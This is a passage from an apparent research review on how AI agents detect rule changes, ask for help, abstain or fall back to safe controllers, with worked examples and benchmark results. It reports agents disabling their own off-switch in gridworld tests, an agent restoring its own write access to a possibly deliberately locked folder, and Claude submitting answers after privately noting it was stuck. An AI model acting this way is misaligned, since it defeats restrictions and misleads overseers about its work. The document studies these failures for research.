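The designers could assume the road is always icy. But the permitted speed grows with the square root of the deceleration, so a car that always allows for 2 m/s² (ice) instead of 8 m/s² (dry road) can drive only half as fast for any given length of clear road. The designers could also have the car measure the grip, but a fallback that rarely runs produces little evidence about whether it still works. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² slows the car equally on both surfaces, so the car has to brake hard for a moment to detect the difference. In 0.3 seconds, hard braking takes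 2.4 m/s off its speed on a dry road and only 0.6 m/s on ice.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want monitors to check such assumptions routinely. Their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would use Simplex around controllers built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. The monitor would check both whether the system is close to danger and whether the conditions assumed in the safety argument still hold. They point out that a shift can invalidate a threshold tuned on test data before anything unsafe happens. No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and it can only cover assumptions that the designers have written down and the system's sensors can test.

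A fallback stays safe after a rule change if the argument for its safety doesn't depend on the rule that changed. The lender's checklist is an example, because applicants with ample verified income can afford small loans under both the old standard and the new one. A law that banned all small loans would make the checklist unsafe, because it approves only small loans.

### When stopping or pulling over does harm

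Many fallback policies amount to stopping, which can be dangerous on a motorway and is impossible for an aircraft in flight. Mehmood and colleagues have their simulated aircraft fly in circles that never cross. This is permanently safe in the model, but a real aircraft would run out of fuel.

A fallback policy can seem safe because the definition of safety leaves out a harm it can cause. In the artificial pancreas, the safe controller switches the insulin pump off, because too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar and the device can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Phan and colleagues count a state as recoverable if blood sugar will not fall too low with the pump off, so by their definition leaving it off is always the cautious choice. But blood sugar can also rise too high, and a person with type 1 diabetes becomes seriously ill after long enough without insulin, so this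 fallback is safe only for a limited time.

Pulling over to the side of the road can do serious harm, although it looks like a better default for a car and Mehmood and colleagues give it as an example of a safe plan. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the event as a side-impact collision. The taxi then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. Cruise confirmed in a statement that this manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), and the company's 30-day report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also mentioned the dragging (Smith, 2024). The woman survived with severe injuries.

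The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the accident for the company. According to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, had misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had an inaccurate estimate of its own position. Together, these errors led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

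No rule had changed. Moving the car out of the road may be sensible after a minor side impact, but it was disastrous with a person underneath. The software's response suited a state that the car wasn't in. Simplex proofs exclude this kind of failure by assumption. Phan and colleagues assume that the full state of the system is known, and they warn that reconstructing it from partial observations is prone to error.

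Jäger and colleagues suggest giving a robot several safe controllers and choosing among them according to the situation, which would help where a single default can't cover every case. But the robot would then have to recognise the situation correctly, which the taxi's software failed to do. When a car's software can't fully determine what happened in a collision, the car might do better to stay where it is and alert a person to look.

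### When the objective is in doubt

Simplex needs a definition of the unsafe states, which the coffee robot lacks when it finds a vase on the worktop. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a cautious policy for this situation. The agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

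One example is a robot that must reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt and doesn't properly account for lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If w is a candidate for the true reward, the probability that Alice would write the reward she did is proportional to

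exp(β × the average true reward, under w, of the behaviour that her reward produces in training),

where β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate. Candidates that differ only about lava predict the same behaviour in a training environment without lava, so Alice's reward is no evidence for one over another, and the robot remains uncertain about lava while being fairly sure about grass.

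Suppose the target is worth 1, each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −2, 0 or 2. The direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour that avoids the lava takes nine.

| Route | If lava is worth −2 | If 0 | If +2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Detour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

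A robot that maximises the average reward takes the direct route, just as it would if it had no doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. If the detour took 11 steps, it would be worth −0.1, so a robot that could stay put for a reward of 0 would do that instead.

In the main experiment, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps were lava. With the method, the robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the reward literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava sensor and relied on 50 raw measurements of each square, which Alice had used to estimate her reward. The method did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as target,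 and the robot then planned with that label.

The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would like. If the unknown square contained gold worth 2, the robot would forgo 2.4 by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will have to ask the designer about such cases. Their method is also limited to rewards that are weighted sums of measured features. It has to solve many planning problems to compare candidate rewards, which is slow in complex environments.

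The worst case also depends on the reference point the designers choose. Rewards are relative, so the calculation needs a reference point that has the same value under every candidate reward function. If that point is the starting position, the robot tends to stay there when its uncertainty is high. If it is the behaviour seen in training, the robot tries to do something similar in the new environment. The second choice worked best in a preliminary comparison, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. By choosing a reference point, the designers are also choosing a fallback, and they must do so before they know what the robot will encounter.

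The appearance of lava is an input shift. Suppose instead that the property's owner decides to reserve the dirt paths for wheelchairs and wants the robot to use the grass. The paths look the same as before. The method's uncertainty comes from what was missing in training, and dirt was present, so nearly all the probability is still on rewards that favour dirt. Even the worst-case plan therefore keeps the robot on the paths.

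### Keeping other options open

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents attainable utility preservation, which discourages actions that would make other goals harder to pursue later, so that a wrong objective does less permanent damage before someone corrects it. The method does not involve inferring what the designer wants.

The designer gives the agent its main reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total it could collect by taking action a now and then pursuing only that reward. The agent also has an action ∅ that does nothing. It maximises

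R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

Suppose a crate lies between the agent and its goal, and there are three auxiliary rewards. If the agent does nothing for one step, it could still collect 10, 20 and 10 from them, or 40 in total. If it pushes the crate into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, those figures fall to 4, 14 and 10. The total change is 12, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 12/40, or about 0.20. If a step around the crate changes the figures by a total of 1, its penalty is about 0.02, and a detour of two extra steps is better than pushing the crate.

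Turner and colleagues tested the method and simpler versions of it in five small gridworlds. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a vase back on a conveyor belt after being rewarded for rescuing it, or block a pallet on its way to a person. The full method passed all five tests with auxiliary rewards chosen at random, and they found that five such rewards could be enough.

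| Version | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| Full method: compares acting with doing nothing at each step, and projects both several steps ahead | None |
| No projection | Off-switch |
| Compares with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| Compares with never having acted at all | Vase |
| Penalises only losses of ability, not gains | Off-switch |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

Which failure occurs depends on what counts as doing nothing. An agent that compares the world with its starting state treats the moving pallet as a change to prevent. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted collects its reward for saving the vase and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

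The off-switch example shows why the agent has to look ahead. If shutdown will come unless the agent disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in operation, then with Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is tiny. If the agent instead projects both choices past the point where shutdown would occur, the difference is large and it leaves the switch alone. This projection requires a model of the environment.

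Too strong a penalty makes the agent useless. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the run and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the net reward for reaching it is 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. When λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job.

The method has an unusual advantage for a learner whose rules may change, because it needs no trigger. The penalty always applies, even after a change in the true objective that the agent cannot observe. If the owners decide next month that they want the crate by the door, it can still be moved there. But the agent will keep pursuing its old reward until someone corrects it, and the penalty does little to prevent harm that is easy to reverse.

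The method also treats doing nothing as harmless by definition. This assumption is right in the pallet test, where the person is waiting for a delivery. If the pallet were out of control and about to injure the person, the same penalty would discourage the agent from stopping it. The penalty can also be wrong after the dynamics change, because the agent learned its auxiliary values under the old ones. For example, a warehouse robot may have learned that it can retrieve any box it pushes into a storeroom. If someone then fits a door that locks behind each box, the push becomes irreversible, but the robot's penalty for it stays small until the robot has learned the new values.

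## Do real systems notice a rule change and ask for help?

The warehouse robot has to notice that the storeroom door now locks before it can change its plans or ask for help. Researchers have tested whether trained agents notice such changes, first in video games and more recently with language models that do tasks on a computer.

### The coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, jumps over gaps and enemies, and scores only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then placed the coin at random. The agents still crossed the gaps and avoided the enemies, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

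This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points on every training level, so the rewards did not favour either goal.

When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 runs that reached it, so it had learned to go right rather than to find the wall. The agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates beside the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible.

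The remedy requires only a small change to training if the designers foresee the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it.

Strictly speaking, moving the coin is an input shift, because a coin is still worth 10 points wherever it lies. But for an agent that ignores coins, the move has the effect of a rule change, because reaching the end of a level used to earn 10 points and now earns none.

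### Asking at random is hard to beat

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, the first agent either chose its own action or took the mentor's. The researchers ran each trigger for asking on 1,000 levels at many thresholds, to compare triggers that made the agent ask equally often.

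Five of the triggers used the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. Under one of them, the agent asked for help when the highest probability fell below a threshold. With the threshold at the 20th percentile of the values seen in training, the agent asked whenever it was less certain than on four-fifths of its training steps.

All five got the coin more often than the agent did alone, with no significant difference between them. However, the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Its confidence fell only after it had made the mistake.

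Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, a novelty detector that learns what normal observations look like and scores how far a new one departs from them. They tested it on the screen image and, separately, on the agent's internal representation of that image, taken from a late layer of its network. Deep-SVDD did slightly better than the five confidence triggers when it used the image, and clearly better when it used the internal representation.

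Asking for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation, did significantly better than the confidence triggers and about as well as the novelty detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking helps because it spreads the mentor's advice over the whole level, so the agent gets some of it before passing the coin.

### What the agent's network left out

To find out whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained two more triggers on the test levels themselves, with the mentor present. Nobody could train this way for an unforeseen change, but the results show roughly how much room there is for improvement. One trigger received the screen image and the other the agent's internal representation. Both did far better than all the earlier triggers, and better than the mentor playing alone.

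The two triggers achieved this in different ways. The image-based trigger asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other asked 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent without one, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

A trigger trained on a representation that included the coin would probably have used it, so Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. This would explain why the confidence triggers and the second novelty detector failed, since they depend on what the network retains. It would not explain why the detector that used the raw image failed, but the researchers point out that a coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

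The evidence that the network doesn't represent the coin is indirect, because it comes from how a trigger behaved rather than from inspecting the network. The critic's estimates were the same with and without a coin, which is consistent with this explanation. But Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so those networks may have retained a little information about it.

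### A second attempt at CoinRun

Plaut's research agenda summarises a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and others, in which the mentor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. The two triggers that did best were simple. With one, the agent asked when its highest action probability fell below a threshold, and with the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble, both established methods, did no better than a baseline that chose at random at the start of each level whether to hand over control. Plaut's group suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually use to test novelty detectors.

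In the 2024 study's random baseline, the agent asked for help with a fixed probability at each step, so the longer a level lasted, the more likely it was to have asked. At 1 per cent per step, the chance that it has asked is 39 per cent after 50 steps and 87 per cent after 200. Levels end early when the agent happens to touch the coin and continue when it runs past, so this rule mostly brings in the mentor where the agent has failed.

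Plaut acknowledges that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were destructive, an agent that asked after a long period without success would ask too late.

The confidence trigger did worse than asking at random in 2024 but was among the best in 2026, possibly because the handover was permanent. When an agent asks for help at the wall, a single move by the mentor helps little, but a mentor who keeps control can go back for the coin.

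### Nineteen environments, no reliable trigger

A single game could be unrepresentative, so Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control") in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. It covers 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent masters one set of tasks without meeting the mentor, then faces different tasks on which the mentor is competent. The starting states and dynamics can both change, but the rewards stay the same. At every step, a trigger selects whether the agent or the mentor acts, so the agent can also take control back.

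The score subtracts a penalty for each step the mentor takes. Suppose the mentor earns 10 points in 50 steps when it plays alone, or 0.2 per step. If the penalty is half of that, a run with 20 mentor steps loses 20 × 0.1 = 2 points. The benchmark repeats the calculation for a range of penalties and combines the results, because users will value a mentor's time differently.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for producing a trigger and evaluated more than 2,600 triggers. No method was consistently better than the others, and all performed substantially worse than a trigger trained directly on the test tasks with the mentor present. The researchers attribute this gap to the fact that the methods can express only simple kinds of rule.

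Danesh and colleagues also propose a rehearsal for choosing a trigger before deployment, in which the fully trained agent plays the mentor and a weaker agent, trained on fewer tasks, plays the learner. To make the rehearsal realistic, the designers have to know roughly how badly the real agent will do on the new tasks. They consider this a minimal assumption, which is fair for a planned move to a new environment, but nobody would have that estimate for an unannounced rule change.

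### Hidden rules that change without notice

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned from one game, a large language model has learned from a vast amount of text and can reason in words about why something has stopped working. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes.

The 256 test episodes imitate decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. For each decision, the model sees the values of several fields and picks one of four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Partway through the episode, the rule changes so that one relevant field is replaced by another and a second field counts in the opposite direction.

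For instance, a model might have to approve, flag, hold or block payments. At first, the hidden rule calls for stronger action on large payments and new accounts. After the change, the number of failed log-ins matters instead of payment size, and old accounts are more suspicious than new ones.

The model learns how much each batch of decisions earned. Between batches, it can make up cases and see what each of the four actions would have been worth. Running these tests is much like asking a mentor who always knows the current rule, and it carries no penalty in the accuracy score.

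The model lists which fields matter and in which direction, once just before the change and again at the end. The recognition score compares these two lists with the real change, based on how many of the reported changes were real and how many of the real changes the model reported. The accuracy score is 0 for random choices and 100 for the best possible ones.

| Model | Recognition of the change | Earlier test cases tried again after the change | Accuracy score |
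|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 63.7% | 10.3 | 67.3 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 47.6% | 7.0 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.5% | 16.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 5.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8% | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.3% | 0.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 10.0% | 0.7 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 0.2 | 8.1 |

Six of the models did clearly better than chance before the change. In the first batch after it, their accuracy scores fell by 26.9 points on average. Over the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

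### Why the models held on to the old rule

Repeating an old test directly checks whether a rule still holds, and within most models, episodes with more repeated tests had better recognition scores. But more testing does not guarantee better results. DeepSeek's model repeated more tests than Gemini's and had lower recognition scores. When Wang and colleagues made testing compulsory, the average number of different test cases rose from 33.9 to 53.8 per episode, while accuracy fell by 2 points.

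Reversals were harder to recognise than replacements. In 17.7 per cent of episodes, the models identified the replacement completely but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to get the field's direction right both before and after the change. The lender's new law is closer to a reversal, since the correct answer for the same file is now different.

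The test is harder in one respect than most real work. The software hides finished cases and the model's own choices and shows only the earnings, so that the model has to collect its own evidence. Keeping the finished cases in view raised accuracy by 9.4 points on average, while removing the rule change raised it by 6.2.

The recognition score also depends on naming the fields involved in a change, but a model only has to suspect a change to hold back. A closer measure of missed changes is how often a model described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change. This happened in 36.3 per cent of the episodes that allowed the comparison, and in 65.6 per cent of those from GPT-6-Luna. A model that suspected a change could run more tests, but it could not decline a case, because every case required one of the four actions.

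### A folder that has become read-only

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Such an agent may rely on unstated assumptions, for example that it can save its results in a certain folder. The researchers had GPT-5.5 solve each task, identified such assumptions in its successful attempts, and altered the computer so that one of them no longer held. The instructions and the test for success stayed the same. The researchers kept an altered task only if the original solution failed on it and GPT-5.5 still solved it at least once.

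Here are the success rates on 140 tasks from the largest of their three test sets.

| Model | Original task | After a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% |

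On the other two sets, average success fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent. Skill at the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, started ahead of Kimi-2.6 and finished 13 points behind it. The selection of tasks may favour GPT-5.5, since every altered task is one that it had solved.

When the instructions told the models about the change but not what to do about it, the models recovered an average of 72 per cent of their lost success, with individual models ranging from 59 to 82 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from discovering and understanding the change during the task, and the rest from the difficulty of working under the new conditions.

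The agents usually had evidence of the change when they failed, since between 91 and 99 per cent of attempts across the three sets involved the altered part of the computer. A language model then judged how far each attempt got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 per cent and revised its plan in 77.5 per cent, compared with only 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed.

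More reasoning before each command helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the altered tasks rose from 41.5 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9 per cent at its highest. Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting and scored four points lower at its highest.

### Training agents to adapt

Training only on unaltered versions of such tasks did little to help a model adapt. After Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 unaltered tasks, its success rose from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on unaltered test tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on altered ones. When they trained it instead on 4,000 tasks and an altered version of each, it solved 29.5 per cent of the altered test tasks. Also requiring the model to label each action with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised this to 37.9 per cent. On a harder set of tasks, training with altered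 versions raised success only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

These experiments measure success by whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that stops to ask whether a folder is read-only for a reason scores the same as one that fails. Singh and colleagues describe one recovery in which the agent restores its own write access. This may be right if the folder was locked by accident, but if an administrator locked it on purpose, a cautious agent should leave it alone. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that agents can complete tasks by violating restrictions, and recommend that evaluations look at behaviour as well as success. Until evaluations do, training agents to adapt could also teach them to work around restrictions.

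### When coding agents ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, gave agents an explicit way to ask for help. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each. A database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without stating how short a quick one is. The agent can't deduce or guess the missing detail, and often discovers the gap only after looking through the data.

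The agent can ask a simulated human a question at any time. A second language model compares the question with a list of the gaps. If the question addresses a gap, the agent gets the missing information. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The agent has to fill every gap to complete the task.

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when the model had to ask for what was missing.

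| Model | Database, all supplied | Database, must ask | Software, all supplied | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These figures understate how well the models ask, because a single unfilled gap fails the whole task. A model that fills each of four gaps 61 per cent of the time, independently, fills all four in only 14 per cent of attempts. The benchmark therefore also reports Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of gaps the agent filled and the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that fills four of five gaps with 50 questions, four of them relevant, scores only 14.5 per cent. On the database tasks, Claude filled 61 per cent of the gaps and GPT-5.4 filled only 23 per cent of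 them. Claude's Ask-F1 on these tasks was 57.5 per cent, the highest in the study.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and carried on with wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more questions on the database tasks, but they were often too broad, and only 36 per cent were relevant. In 45 per cent of the failures that the researchers class as "alignment" failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

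All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may ask more sensibly. The benchmark also tests whether models ask when information is missing from the start, not when a rule changes. AdaExploreBench and the terminal tasks do change the rules, but neither gives credit for declining or handing over the task. So none of the three studies shows how often a language model would stop and ask after an unannounced rule change if asking earned credit.

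### Rewarding useful questions

Ordinary coding tests give a lucky guess the same score as an answer reached by asking a question. Trinh and colleagues instead rewarded useful questions when training Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had discovered.

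Under this scoring, a successful question in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points and a useless one loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of success is above about 15 per cent. A designer with busier staff would set a larger penalty for useless questions, which would raise that threshold.

The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. The trained model filled more gaps, asked a larger share of relevant questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve by itself. That is plausible, but the same simulated human judged the questions in both kinds of task, so part of the gain could come from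 learning to phrase questions in a way the simulated human accepts.

### Monopoly with altered rules

An agent can notice change far better when it has an explicit description of the rules. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for the board game Monopoly that stores the conditions and effects of every action as logical rules. Before each observation, the agent calculates what the board should look like. If the real board differs, or if another player does something that should be impossible, it concludes that a rule has changed.

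The agent can also work out the new rule. Suppose a player with 500 dollars pays the fine to leave jail. The agent's rules set the fine at 50, so it expects the player to have 450 left, but it observes 477. It then tries every possible fine from 1 to 500, finds that only 23 fits the observation, and uses that figure in its planning from then on.

A separate team ran the main evaluation and kept the rule changes secret. It introduced more than 60 changes, one at a time, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. The changes included new actions, new dealings between players (such as loans) and new relations between properties (such as a requirement to build evenly on all properties of one colour). The agent detected every change in eight of the nine combinations of type and difficulty. In the ninth, the hardest changes to relations, it detected 80 per cent. It raised no false alarms.

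The agent's performance also held up after the changes. In a separate test, Thai and colleagues switched off the part that detects and adapts to new rules. Without it, the share of games won fell from 83 to 76 per cent with new actions, from 82 to 68 per cent with new relations and from 90 to 73 per cent with new dealings.

The agent missed changes only where it never took the action that would have revealed them. For example, the rule about building evenly might apply only to the green properties, which are among the hardest to collect. An agent that never owns all of them won't discover the rule.

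Rule changes are unusually easy to detect in Monopoly because the designers knew the original rules completely and, once the dice have landed, those rules fix exactly what each action does. A single wrong bank balance therefore proves that a rule has changed. A dropped object would not prove this for a robot whose grip already fails 5 per cent of the time. A lender could write down the old credit law as precisely as the rules of Monopoly, but it would still need some correct decisions to compare that law with.

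### Finding the cause of a missed change

When the rules change, an agent may have no evidence of the change, its network may discard the evidence, or it may have the evidence and not act on it. Designers need to know which problem occurred, because a fix for one may not help with the others.

We can check the agent's logs to find out whether it had any evidence of the rule change. If the Monopoly player never owned the green properties, a more sensitive trigger would not have helped. The player would have needed to try an action it normally avoids, or to hear about the new rule from someone else. A more sensitive trigger also doesn't help when the change doesn't affect anything the agent observes, as an earlier section proved for changed labels when only the inputs are visible.

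If the evidence did reach the agent, the designers can repeat the comparison from CoinRun by using examples of the change to train one trigger on the raw observations and another on the agent's internal representation. If only the first trigger responds to the change, the network has probably discarded the evidence, and no threshold on the agent's own confidence can recover it. A separate monitor that receives the raw observations might recover it, as might more varied training, such as the 2 per cent of levels with a displaced coin.

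Telling an agent that the rules have changed is a useful test if the agent understands instructions. If it succeeds once told, it had the skill to adapt but failed either to discover the change or to work out what the change meant. To separate those two failures, designers have to examine the attempts step by step, as Singh and colleagues did. AdaExploreBench's results probably mix several causes. GPT-6-Luna hardly ever repeated an old test, so it gathered little evidence, while DeepSeek's model gathered a lot but often drew the wrong conclusion.

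When an agent notices a problem but carries on, its designers can intervene without waiting for better training. In HiL-Bench, Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck. A simple program could search for such statements and, when it found one, hold back the answer and send the task to a person. It would catch only doubts that the agent puts into words, so it would have done little for the GPT models, which seldom expressed any.

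## What do abstention, deferral and fallback cost in usefulness?

A program that holds back an agent's answer whenever the agent writes that it is stuck will stop some wrong answers and some right ones. Either way, a person has to look at the task and the user has to wait. How readily the program should hold back answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much of a burden the review and the wait would be.

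### Pricing errors, reviews and delay

Over a batch of cases, a cautious system costs

E × (errors made) + N × (needless interventions) + W × (hours of waiting),

where E, N and W are the prices of one error, one needless intervention and one hour. An intervention is needless if the learner would have been right. The formula doesn't charge for the reviewer's work on the other interventions, on the view that someone would have had to correct the error anyway.

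Suppose the learner's answer to a case is wrong with probability q, and a review takes t hours and always gives the right answer. Letting the learner answer costs q × E on average, while a review costs (1 − q) × N + W × t. The review is cheaper when q is above

(N + W × t) / (E + N).

This is Chow's rule again, with the cost of abstaining split into review and delay. If a wrong decision costs the lender €1,900, a needless review €100 and an hour of delay €5, and a review takes 20 hours, the threshold is 200/2,000, or 10 per cent. Changing one figure at a time moves the threshold as follows.

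| Change | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A wrong decision costs €9,900 | 2% |
| A needless review costs €300 | 18% |
| A review takes 60 hours | 20% |
| A review takes no time | 5% |

The lender's 1,000 old files, on which the classifier's confidence was accurate, show what the threshold does to the total.

| Files that officers review | Errors left | Needless reviews | Hours of waiting | Total cost |
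|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 0 | 0 | €144,400 |
| 100 with 60% confidence | 36 | 60 | 2,000 | €84,400 |
| 200 with 80% or less | 16 | 140 | 4,000 | €64,400 |
| 400 with 95% or less | 6 | 330 | 8,000 | €84,400 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 924 | 20,000 | €192,400 |

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the officers get 8 per cent of the files wrong, a review removes less risk, so the threshold rises from 10 to 17.6 per cent.

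The formula finds the best threshold only if q is right, and q is wrong after a rule change. The classifier estimates a 1 per cent chance that "grant" is the wrong decision for the applicant with the steady job. A threshold low enough to send her file to review would send every file to review, which is worse than reviewing none in a year when the law stays the same.

### A bonus for abstaining

In some problems, we see only the result of the choice we made. A doctor who prescribes one of two drugs, for example, sees only how the patient does on that drug. For such cases, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the loss from abstaining directly in the objective. A policy that abstains on a patient earns the average result of the two treatments, as if it had tossed a coin, plus a fixed bonus p.

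Suppose one drug cures 60 per cent of a certain kind of patient and the other cures 56 per cent. Choosing between them by coin toss would cure 58 per cent. Abstaining counts as the coin-toss rate plus p, so with p = 0.03 it counts as 61 per cent, and the policy should abstain. If the better drug cured 70 per cent, abstaining would count as 66 per cent, and the policy should prescribe that drug. The policy should abstain whenever the difference between the two cure rates is smaller than 2p.

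The algorithm splits the past cases into two halves. It uses one half to find the policy with the best estimated results and all the others that do nearly as well. It then changes each of these near-best policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one. It uses the other half to pick the version with the highest value, including the bonus.

Abstaining lets the policy learn faster. With n past cases, its shortfall against the best policy that never abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(pn), whereas ordinary methods generally achieve only 1/√n. It takes a lot of data to tell which of two nearly equal treatments is better, and the bonus lets the policy skip patients for whom the choice is that close. But the hospital gets the bonus only if whoever takes over the case does better than a coin toss by p. If nobody does, the guarantee returns to the slower 1/√n rate.

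The bonus can also guard against rule changes. Suppose the results for each kind of patient may have shifted by up to α since the data were collected. In the worst case, a firm choice loses α and a coin toss loses only half of that, because the shift may affect the treatment that the coin didn't pick. Sawarni and colleagues prove that preparing for this worst case is the same as setting p to α/2. Unlike most results on abstention, this offers a guarantee against a real change of rule, but it suits small changes. The new credit law turns a right decision into a wrong one, so α would have to be at least 1 and the policy would abstain wherever it had any doubt.

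When nobody knows what p should be, the data can help choose it. The researchers run the algorithm with several bonuses, use an existing baseline policy wherever it abstains, and adopt the first combined policy that beats the baseline in a statistical test on fresh data. In simulations with 1,000 or more cases, this improved on the baseline more often than three rival methods did, and it kept the risk of adopting something worse at or below 5 per cent. With 500 cases or fewer, testing the policy with the best estimated results did better.

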